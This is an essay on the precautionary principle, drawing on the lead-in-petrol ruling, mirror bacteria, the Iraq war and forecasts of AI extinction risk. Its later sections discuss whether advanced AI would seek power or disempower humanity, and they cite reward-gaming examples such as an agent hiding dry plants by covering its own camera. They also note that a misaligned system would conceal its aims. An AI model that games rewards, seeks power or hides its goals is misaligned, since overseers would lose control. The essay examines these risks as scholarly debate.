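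Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous, that people absorb some of it from the air, or that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. They disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol. Everyone has some lead in their blood, usually between 10 and 40 micrograms per 100 grams, and the EPA treated anything above 40 as a warning sign. Clear symptoms of poisoning appear at 80 to 100 micrograms, and sometimes at 50 or 60. People also took in lead from food, and small children swallowed flakes of old paint. Researchers could not find a group of people who had breathed no lead, and it would have been unethical to give volunteers lead to test its effects.

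They did run some milder experiments. In one, volunteer prisoners lived for weeks in a sealed chamber and breathed measured amounts of lead for 23 hours a day. Among those who breathed 10.9 micrograms per cubic metre, about twice the level in the most polluted cities, average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms in 18 weeks. Prisoners on the same diet who breathed almost no lead showed no significant change. The companies objected that even the heavily exposed men had not reached 40. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote the majority opinion, replied that they were in effect complaining that the researchers had stopped before poisoning the men. In another experiment, researchers fed a man lead they could trace for 160 days and concluded that 28 per cent of the lead in his blood had come from the air, which contained lead at a concentration common in large cities. However, they had full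 results only for him.

The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes without damage. Congress had required an actual "adverse effect" on health elsewhere in the same Act, so it presumably meant something different by "will endanger." Ethyl also argued that the harm must at least be probable, but Wright held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can endanger people as much as a large risk of a small one. He relied on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. The theory that drinking the water caused cancer was respectable but unproven. The judges ordered the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was somewhat remote.

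This reasoning is close to acting on the expected loss, with words like "significant" in place of numbers. It therefore supports acting without a precise probability, but not without any idea of the probability. Wright also ruled out "hunches or wild guesses". The ruling did not oblige the EPA to act, because the majority thought they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

Judge Wilkey, joined in dissent by two other judges, thought the disagreement over the legal standard had become semantic. He objected mainly that the evidence was speculative and the procedure unfair. Every other government department that commented on the EPA's first two papers on lead and health had criticised them. After a court gave it 30 days to decide, the agency published a third paper on the same day as the final rules, without a formal comment period. Judge MacKinnon dissented separately. He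 agreed that the law was precautionary, but wanted the EPA to show a danger with a "rational, demonstrable basis in fact", and would have sent the rules back for more work. So even the dissenters did not insist that the EPA wait until people had been harmed. In Manson's terms, the judges disagreed mostly about the knowledge condition.

Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average American's blood lead fell by more than three-quarters, as refiners took lead out of petrol and manufacturers took it out of food cans. Researchers have since found that lead harms children's intelligence at levels well below 40 micrograms, so the EPA's warning level was, if anything, too high. As with Hansson's unreinforced bridge, the good outcome doesn't prove the decision was reasonable on the evidence available in 1973.

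### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

The EPA had a great deal of evidence about lead, even if it was inconclusive. Philosophers have also proposed a rule for people who know what might happen but have no useful idea of the probabilities. Under this rule, which decision theorists call maximin, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a walker who has not seen a weather forecast can take either an exposed ridge or a valley path. The worst outcome on the ridge is death by lightning, and the worst in the valley is wet feet. Under maximin she takes the valley path, and she only has to rank the outcomes to decide this.

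This rule is far too cautious to follow in general. Suppose one job pays either £6,000 or £7,000, and another, for the same work, pays either £5,000 or £15,000 (figures adapted from an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Anyone following the rule would take the first job because its worst outcome is £1,000 better, even if each job had a 99 per cent chance of paying its higher amount. The expected pay would then be £6,990 in the first job and £14,900 in the second.

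John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only in special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's criteria into a precautionary principle for environmental threats. Gardiner considers the rule reasonable when four conditions hold.

1. Nobody can give probabilities for the outcomes, or any that they give are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
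3. The other options could lead to outcomes that are unacceptable.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The walker meets these conditions if she gives up only a slightly better view. The job-seeker does not, because most people care a good deal about an extra £8,000 and could tolerate losing £1,000. Gardiner's own everyday example, buying insurance, fits the conditions about gains and losses quite well. But insurers have good statistics on fires, so the condition about missing probabilities holds only for an owner who has never seen those statistics.

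Critics can object that calling an outcome realistic already implies that its probability is above some level. This seems right, but that judgement is much easier than estimating the probability. The owner of a twenty-year-old car can be sure that the chance of a breakdown this winter is more than one in a million without knowing whether it is 5 or 30 per cent. Sandin and colleagues make the same point in defending a minimum probability below which the principle would not apply. The rule therefore still requires some thought about likelihood, and where to set the minimum is a separate dispute.

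Gardiner's other conditions matter too, as an example from Hansson shows. A lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to the land animals that drink there. Some scientists think only the treatment can save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and some think it will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

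| Option | Treatment would save the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under the worst-outcome rule, it is better to do nothing, and Hansson considers this the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer to minimise regret, which is the gap between what people get and the best they could have had. Under that rule, the people deciding should treat the lake. The worst-outcome rule favours doing nothing only because the lake might be doomed anyway, in which case the treatment would harm the animals for no benefit. That seems a poor reason to give up the chance of saving the lake. Gardiner's conditions do not allow the worst-outcome rule here, because a dead lake is hardly an acceptable minimum and the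 people deciding care very much about doing better.

### Sunstein's criticism and his narrower principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that broad versions of the principle, such as Wingspread's, give no guidance. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and other works, he argues that most decisions carry risks on every side. A ban on the insecticide DDT protects wildlife but may leave people more exposed to malaria. Testing new drugs for longer means that fewer patients suffer unexpected side effects, but others die waiting for a treatment. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Taken literally, a rule against every activity that threatens harm would forbid both using DDT and banning it.

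Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they notice some dangers and overlook others. A recent accident comes to mind more easily than a slow increase in disease, new technologies seem more suspicious than natural hazards, and losing something feels worse than never getting it. If people consider the danger from the pesticide but not from the mosquito, the principle seems to give clear guidance.

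He would keep a narrower principle for catastrophes. In its mildest form, officials should take the expected loss from a catastrophe seriously even when the catastrophe is very unlikely, and should include knock-on effects such as panic and economic collapse. In a stronger form, they may pay somewhat more than the expected loss, as a homeowner does for insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, they may sometimes choose the option that eliminates the worst outcome. In every case they must count the precaution's costs and check that it doesn't create a comparable danger.

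Most of this is compatible with acting on the expected loss, and Sunstein clearly departs from that view only when probabilities cannot be assigned. But his principle is harder to use to set a budget, because how much extra to pay for protection is a matter of judgement.

### Precautions that the principle would forbid

In 2002, before *Laws of Fear*, Sandin and colleagues answered a version of the charge that the principle forbids everything. Some critics had argued that any action might conceivably lead to disaster, so the principle would forbid both taking a day off work and going in, since either could start a world war. Sandin and colleagues reply that the principle applies only when there is some evidence of a hazard, and that they could find no authoritative version without this requirement. This answers the objection about far-fetched disasters but does not help with DDT and malaria,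 because there is good evidence for both dangers.

For cases like that, they recommend applying the principle to the precautions as well. If officials consider only the pesticide's harms, they may ban it and cause a famine, but they would make the same mistake if they calculated the expected loss and left out the famine. This is a fair defence against the charge that only this principle leads officials to overlook side effects. But if officials find a plausible threat from both the pesticide and the ban, applying the principle to both produces the deadlock that Sunstein describes.

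Steel's more detailed answer is to require that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also rule that precaution out. For example, there is a plausible mechanism by which greenhouse gases could cause a catastrophe but, he thinks, none by which a carbon tax could. A rule against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax, even though the tax will harm some people. A rule against all possible harms would forbid both the emissions and the tax. So the principle can give clear guidance if it is restricted to catastrophes and the remedy is not itself catastrophic, but it cannot settle a choice with plausible catastrophes on both sides. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, for example, might disrupt the rains on which hundreds of millions of people depend, and not spraying them might lead to extreme heat. Anyone who has to make this choice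 needs at least a rough comparison of the probabilities.

Other critics call the precautionary principle unscientific. Some of its defenders have invited this criticism by proposing to give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm objected that this could distort people's beliefs. Sandin and colleagues avoid the problem by weighing the evidence in the usual way and changing only how much of it is needed before anyone acts. Courts similarly require less proof for a civil claim than for a criminal conviction, so a jury may acquit a man of assault and a civil court may still order him to pay damages on the same evidence.

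Martin Peterson, who helped write that defence, published "The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent" in 2006. He considered a rule that he thought any supporter of the principle would have to accept. If two actions each have a non-negligible chance of leading to an equally terrible outcome, which he calls "fatal", and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, we should choose the other. He proved that nobody can combine this rule with three requirements that look reasonable.

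- Preferences between actions must be complete and consistent.
- Nobody should prefer an action to another that turns out at least as well in every possible case.
- If the ordinary outcomes of an action become somewhat less attractive, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the last requirement with a gamble with four equally likely results of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and then moving another 10 points from −10 to −5 makes it as good as it was before. Peterson concluded that the principle can't guide our decisions, although it might still guide our beliefs.

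Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's proof but rejects its assumptions. He objects that Peterson assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many supporters consider the principle most useful when nobody has such a list. People who used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, for example, had not listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome. He also argues that the compensation requirement contradicts the idea behind precaution, which is that no ordinary benefit can make up for certain outcomes, so its conflict with the principle is unsurprising.

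His other objection is that Peterson's rule compares actions only by the most likely way each could go fatally wrong. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear power station that a team could repair in two ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first method kills the team if the leak has one particular cause, which has a 10 per cent chance of being the real one. The second kills them if the leak has any of five other causes, each with a 4 per cent chance. Peterson's rule ranks the second method higher because 4 is less than 10, but no cautious person would, because its total risk is 20 per cent, twice that of the first.

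This last objection seems the strongest, since it shows that supporters of precaution have good reason to reject the rule that Peterson refuted. The argument about compensation is less convincing as a general claim. People accept a tiny risk of death when they drive to a restaurant for a pleasant evening, and the value of a statistical life depends on such trade-offs. The argument is more plausible if only catastrophes count as fatal. Boyer-Kassem suspects that a rule which took account of the likelihood and severity of every fatal outcome would be coherent, though he doesn't claim to have shown that the principle itself is. Such a rule would also be much closer to expected loss.

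### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules. A mirror bacterium would be built from them throughout. Nobody has made one, so there are no cases of harm to count, and there is no similar organism whose record could be used instead.

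In December 2024, 38 scientists (the number given in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed, and published a 299-page technical report. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by academics at the National University of Singapore, explains the scientists' reasoning. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they would probably fail to respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them either. If some escaped from a laboratory, they could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, other animals and plants. Chemists could make mirror versions of antibiotics, but these would work much less well in patients whose immune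 systems were not helping.

Much of this is uncertain. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients, which might keep their numbers down. The Singapore academics accept that many of the risks are extrapolations, and that nobody can confirm some of them without making the organism. The case for not insisting on proof is unusually strong here, because the experiment needed to get it could release the bacteria.

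Gardiner's conditions fit mirror bacteria well. Nobody has a well-supported probability of catastrophe, and the worst outcome would clearly be unacceptable. The threat is realistic in his sense because it follows from what biologists know about immunity and digestion, although some of the steps are unproven. We would also lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists can make medically useful reversed molecules without making anything that reproduces. These molecules are useful because the body is slow to break them down, and one drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

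Some of the people calling for restraint had something to lose by it. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the warning, had been one of four leaders of a publicly funded project on mirror cells, according to *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column in Mint. The columnist thinks the voluntary halt has held partly because the field was small and neither investors nor governments had staked much on being first. A halt would probably be much harder to agree on if mirror bacteria were already profitable.

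The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall have defended the halt with a weaker argument. Their 2026 article, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out*, concludes that if an escape could be existential, "even the remotest possibility of that occurring must be taken seriously". Taken literally, this would apply to any existential risk that is merely possible. The case against mirror bacteria doesn't need this claim, because it rests on a specific mechanism. Wain-Hobson objects instead that the two microbiologists support research that makes ordinary viruses more dangerous, which he thinks fails the same tests.

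In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. However, there is still no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimated that mirror life could be ten to thirty years away.

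The remaining disagreement is about where to stop. Some steps towards a mirror bacterium also lead to useful drugs and better synthetic cells. Banning research too early would give up these benefits, while banning it too late might leave only a short step to the organism itself. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. The Singapore academics suggest increasing scrutiny as researchers combine more of the necessary abilities.

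### The one per cent doctrine and Iraq

Governments have also used precautionary reasoning to justify force. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a briefing in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. By his account, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind believes this reasoning shaped American policy, including the decision to invade Iraq in March 2003.

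How much it influenced that decision is uncertain. In public, Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which is a claim about evidence, not about a 1 per cent chance. But President Bush argued in October 2002 that America could not wait for a smoking gun that might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. The fear also had some basis in evidence, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had run a secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

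Cheney's doctrine nevertheless goes wrong at the first step, because it starts with a probability and multiplies it by a hundred, whereas Gardiner's rule is for people who have no usable probability. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If officials treat the attack as certain, a war that prevents it but kills 50,000 people will seem to save 50,000 lives overall. On the actual probability, the war would kill fifty times as many people as it would be expected to save. Treating a small chance as a certainty does no damage when a parent is moving tablets off the kitchen floor, because the precaution takes almost no effort.

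Invading Iraq was not, and its worst outcome was also terrible. Iraq Body Count, which records deaths from news reports and other sources, has documented more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence between the invasion and the American withdrawal in 2011. Planners could not have known that figure, but a long and bloody war was plainly a realistic possibility. The invasion might also have caused the attack it was meant to prevent. In October 2002 the CIA told Congress that Saddam Hussein seemed unwilling for the time being to use chemical or biological weapons against the United States, but might become much less restrained if he thought an American attack was inevitable. Under the worst-outcome rule, the invasion was not clearly the cautious choice. It also fails Sunstein's test, which requires officials to check whether a precaution creates a danger comparable to the one it removes.

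Inspections were also a cheaper way than war to find out more about Iraq's weapons, and UN inspectors had returned to the country in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Even without knowing this, a government following the Rio version would have had to ask whether war was cost-effective while the inspectors were still at work.

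## The case for waiting for evidence

When American troops entered Iraq in 2003, inspectors had been investigating for three months whether the danger was real. People who prefer to wait for evidence think governments often make this mistake of taking a drastic step when they could still learn more by less drastic means. They allow for some action against a possible catastrophe, but think an expensive or coercive measure needs better support than a possibility and a guess at its probability.

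Suppose a resident tells the town council that a bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing this year. The councillors would ask how she knows. If she has photographed a crack in one of the supports, they might close the bridge that afternoon. If she only has a strong feeling, they would probably send an engineer and leave the bridge open, because closing it would cut off the shops and slow the ambulances. She gives the same probability in both cases, but only the crack justifies closing the bridge.

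Waiting can also save a lot of money. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a cliff is eroding fast enough to threaten a village. A sea wall would cost £10 million, and a two-year survey costing £100,000 would show whether the village needs one. Surveying first would cost £2.1 million on average, because the villagers would pay for the survey and have only a one-in-five chance of having to pay for the wall. The saving comes from option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The calculation assumes that the cliff will hold for two years, and whether it is safe to assume that a catastrophe won't happen during the wait is a separate question.

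The fullest versions of these arguments come from the dispute over AI, where some proposals would halt development of the most advanced systems.

### Guesses and calculated probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such forecasts in general, and think companies may find them helpful, but governments can force people to comply. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that in a liberal democracy this explanation shouldn't rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, if a government restricted "open" AI models, which anyone can download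 and modify, the people who lost out could fairly ask how it had arrived at a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting similar past cases. A car insurer's estimate may vary by 20 per cent or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar, but that is accurate enough to set a price. For extinction by AI, nobody has a suitable group of past cases. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether engineers will build a system far more intelligent than humans, or whether they would lose control of it.

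A forecaster might instead calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often larger ones that nobody has seen occur. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. This works because an impact is a purely physical event. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no accepted theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

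Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can still appeal to her record of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument, though often a good one, fails for forecasts of extinction, because someone who is good at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting extinctions. The usual ways of scoring forecasts also barely penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Establishing that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

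These numbers are so large partly because the scores mix a few exaggerated forecasts with many accurate ones. If we looked only at the events to which the second forecaster gave exactly 1 per cent, we would find that about 0.5 per cent of them happened, and a few thousand would be enough to reveal the error. But nobody has a record of thousands of forecasts about anything like human extinction, so the practical conclusion still holds.

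Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons why the estimates might be too low, but set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to impose a ban, but not for finding out how dangerous AI is, which requires looking for errors in both directions.

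### What the forecasters think

The largest attempt to get careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's 2023 summary, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

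Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. Later results make that choice less obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

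This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right about how dangerous it is. The institute found no significant link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks, so we can't tell from the results so far whom to believe. One finding counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had doubted that combining many people's forecasts would make them more accurate. On the resolved questions, the median forecast was much better than the typical individual one. However, taking a median removes only the errors that people don't share, and on AI both groups were wrong in the same direction.

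The Forecasting Research Institute ran its latest comparable survey in May and June 2026. As *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, the survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if it progresses rapidly. We can't tell whether experts have become more worried by comparing these figures with the 3 per cent from 2022, because the new figures concern a smaller disaster and each depends on an assumption about progress. The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters thought this slightly more likely than the experts did, at 70 per cent against 62. The two groups may therefore disagree less about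 whether AI will do serious damage than about whether it could cause extinction.

Another series of surveys, by the research group AI Impacts, covers people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean rose less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 per cent. People probably answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a modest share of them change their minds.

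| Survey | Outcome | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Experts | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | AI researchers | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | AI researchers | 10% |
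| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | Experts | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, rapid progress | Experts | 10% |

Only 10 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the group warns that even experts may be wrong about a danger with no precedent. The answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Respondents thought that machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

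Surveys also use "catastrophic" to mean very different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, a million deaths are 142 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion, so an official can't do much with a probability that might refer to either.

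### Would advanced AI seek power?

If the numbers are guesses, the case for early action on AI has to rest on a mechanism, as the case against mirror bacteria does. The best-known mechanism is that advanced AI systems would try to gain power over people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets this out as a chain of claims: people will be able to build powerful systems that make and carry out plans, and will have strong incentives to do so; building "aligned" systems, meaning roughly ones that pursue the goals people intended, will be much harder than building ones that merely seem good enough to use; some of the misaligned systems will seek power; and humanity will eventually lose control permanently.

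The claim about seeking power usually relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. Having money and equipment and not being switched off help with any goal, whether it is curing a disease or winning at chess, so systems with very different goals might all pursue power as a means to them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion also requires more than some interest in power, since many people want a pay rise but very few want to rule the world. AI systems would have to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad calls this "catastrophic goal pursuit"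 and thinks nobody has given a good argument that AI systems would engage in it.

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe usually point out how hard it is to give a system exactly the right goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will happen and that some will escape notice. But a system that put slightly too much weight on whether people drink green tea would also be misaligned, and it would threaten nobody. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight on another goal that it outweighed this concern. He thinks the known examples are much less severe than this, and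 that many of them involve very simple systems.

Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand human values too well to make such crude errors. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Its answer was no, and it gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since people can explain why an act is wrong and still do it. A model's answers in a short conversation may be a poor guide to its behaviour during a long task, and Thorstad notes that a system which wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to say so.

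His main criticism doesn't depend on that test. He also argues that mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit either. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and try to show that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. If he is right, the leading arguments have failed to prove that AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree, though it still might. That is reason enough to wait for someone who wants an established mechanism before restricting AI, but someone who, like Steel, asks only for a scientifically plausible mechanism might still favour restrictions.

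The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that today's systems are the wrong ones to study. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to do most of what sceptics now call impossible. If this is correct, tests of present models reveal little about the danger. But this forecast, too, has no past cases to support it, so a sceptic can raise the same objections to it.

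*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. It found that optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what current AI systems can do, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. So more evidence will help settle the disagreement only if it bears on one of those questions.

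### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments that are waiting for evidence to take measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe, including a negligible one. The most important of these is resilience, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* defines as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. For example, a hospital with a backup generator can keep its ventilators running when a storm, a cyberattack or a builder's mistake cuts the power, even if its managers don't know which of these is most likely.

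In that essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how people adapted to earlier threats to computers. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, they caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report security flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and repairing faults faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Software that finds flaws far faster than any human has been freely available for years, and it has helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they recommend better checks on orders for synthetic genetic material. These measures would also help against attackers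 who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to restrict people before anyone has demonstrated harm, place the burden on someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

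Controls on nuclear weapons are harder to dismiss. Kapoor and Narayanan think they have been enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is difficult to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction would work for only a few months unless governments kept making it stricter. If a government relied on restrictions alone, one discovery that made models much cheaper to build could leave everybody unprotected. Supporters of restrictions could reply that a few months would be valuable if governments used the time to strengthen their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for milder measures, such as testing a model before its release.

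In October 2026, in an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, they rejected the idea that people who warn of extinction only want to attract investors or influence regulation. They think the warnings are sincere but wrong. However, they agree with these people that society spends far too little on protection against catastrophes. Governments ignored years of warnings about pandemics, and the danger to computer networks gets even less attention. Lloyd's of London doesn't insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks because insurers might not be able to bear the losses. Even before recent advances in AI, Narayanan was teaching students that a chain of failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for a long time. Few security researchers study the problem.

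This view overlaps with the case for acting on expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor say that calculations of expected loss are very good at showing how badly prepared we are for catastrophes, and they accept using them for biological risks. They object to using them for extinction by AI, where they see no well-grounded path from cause to effect. They want evidence that a catastrophe could happen in a particular way, but they don't require that anyone has already been harmed. They think we already have such evidence for pandemics and cyberattacks.

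Resilience works only if enough people and institutions survive to recover, so it would do little against a sudden existential catastrophe. It also depends on many agencies passing laws, finding money and cooperating, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American government isn't known for doing well. If governments neither restrict a dangerous technology nor prepare for its effects, waiting leaves people unprotected.

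### Bad estimates and late evidence

Shortly after the 2024 essay appeared, a reader named Aryeh Englander replied on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. He added that Narayanan and Kapoor could not be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Englander supported policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but thought they should also be good policies if the danger is high. Backup generators are clearly useful even if the danger is negligible, but on their own they would be a poor response to a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

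Bad estimates don't justify ignoring a danger. Suppose an official thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Her overall estimate is then slightly more than 5 per cent. If she learns that the higher figure has almost no support, and gives it only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, her overall estimate falls to about 0.11 per cent, which is still about eleven times the lower figure.

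Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the official has guessed those weights as well. With this method, anyone could make a danger seem important by proposing a frightening number. In their essay, they imagine announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. If the official gave that claim a 1 in 100 chance of being right, she would have to plan for a 0.8 per cent chance of a landing. She needs some reason to take a number seriously before she includes it. People also disagree about how high the resulting probability must be before she acts.

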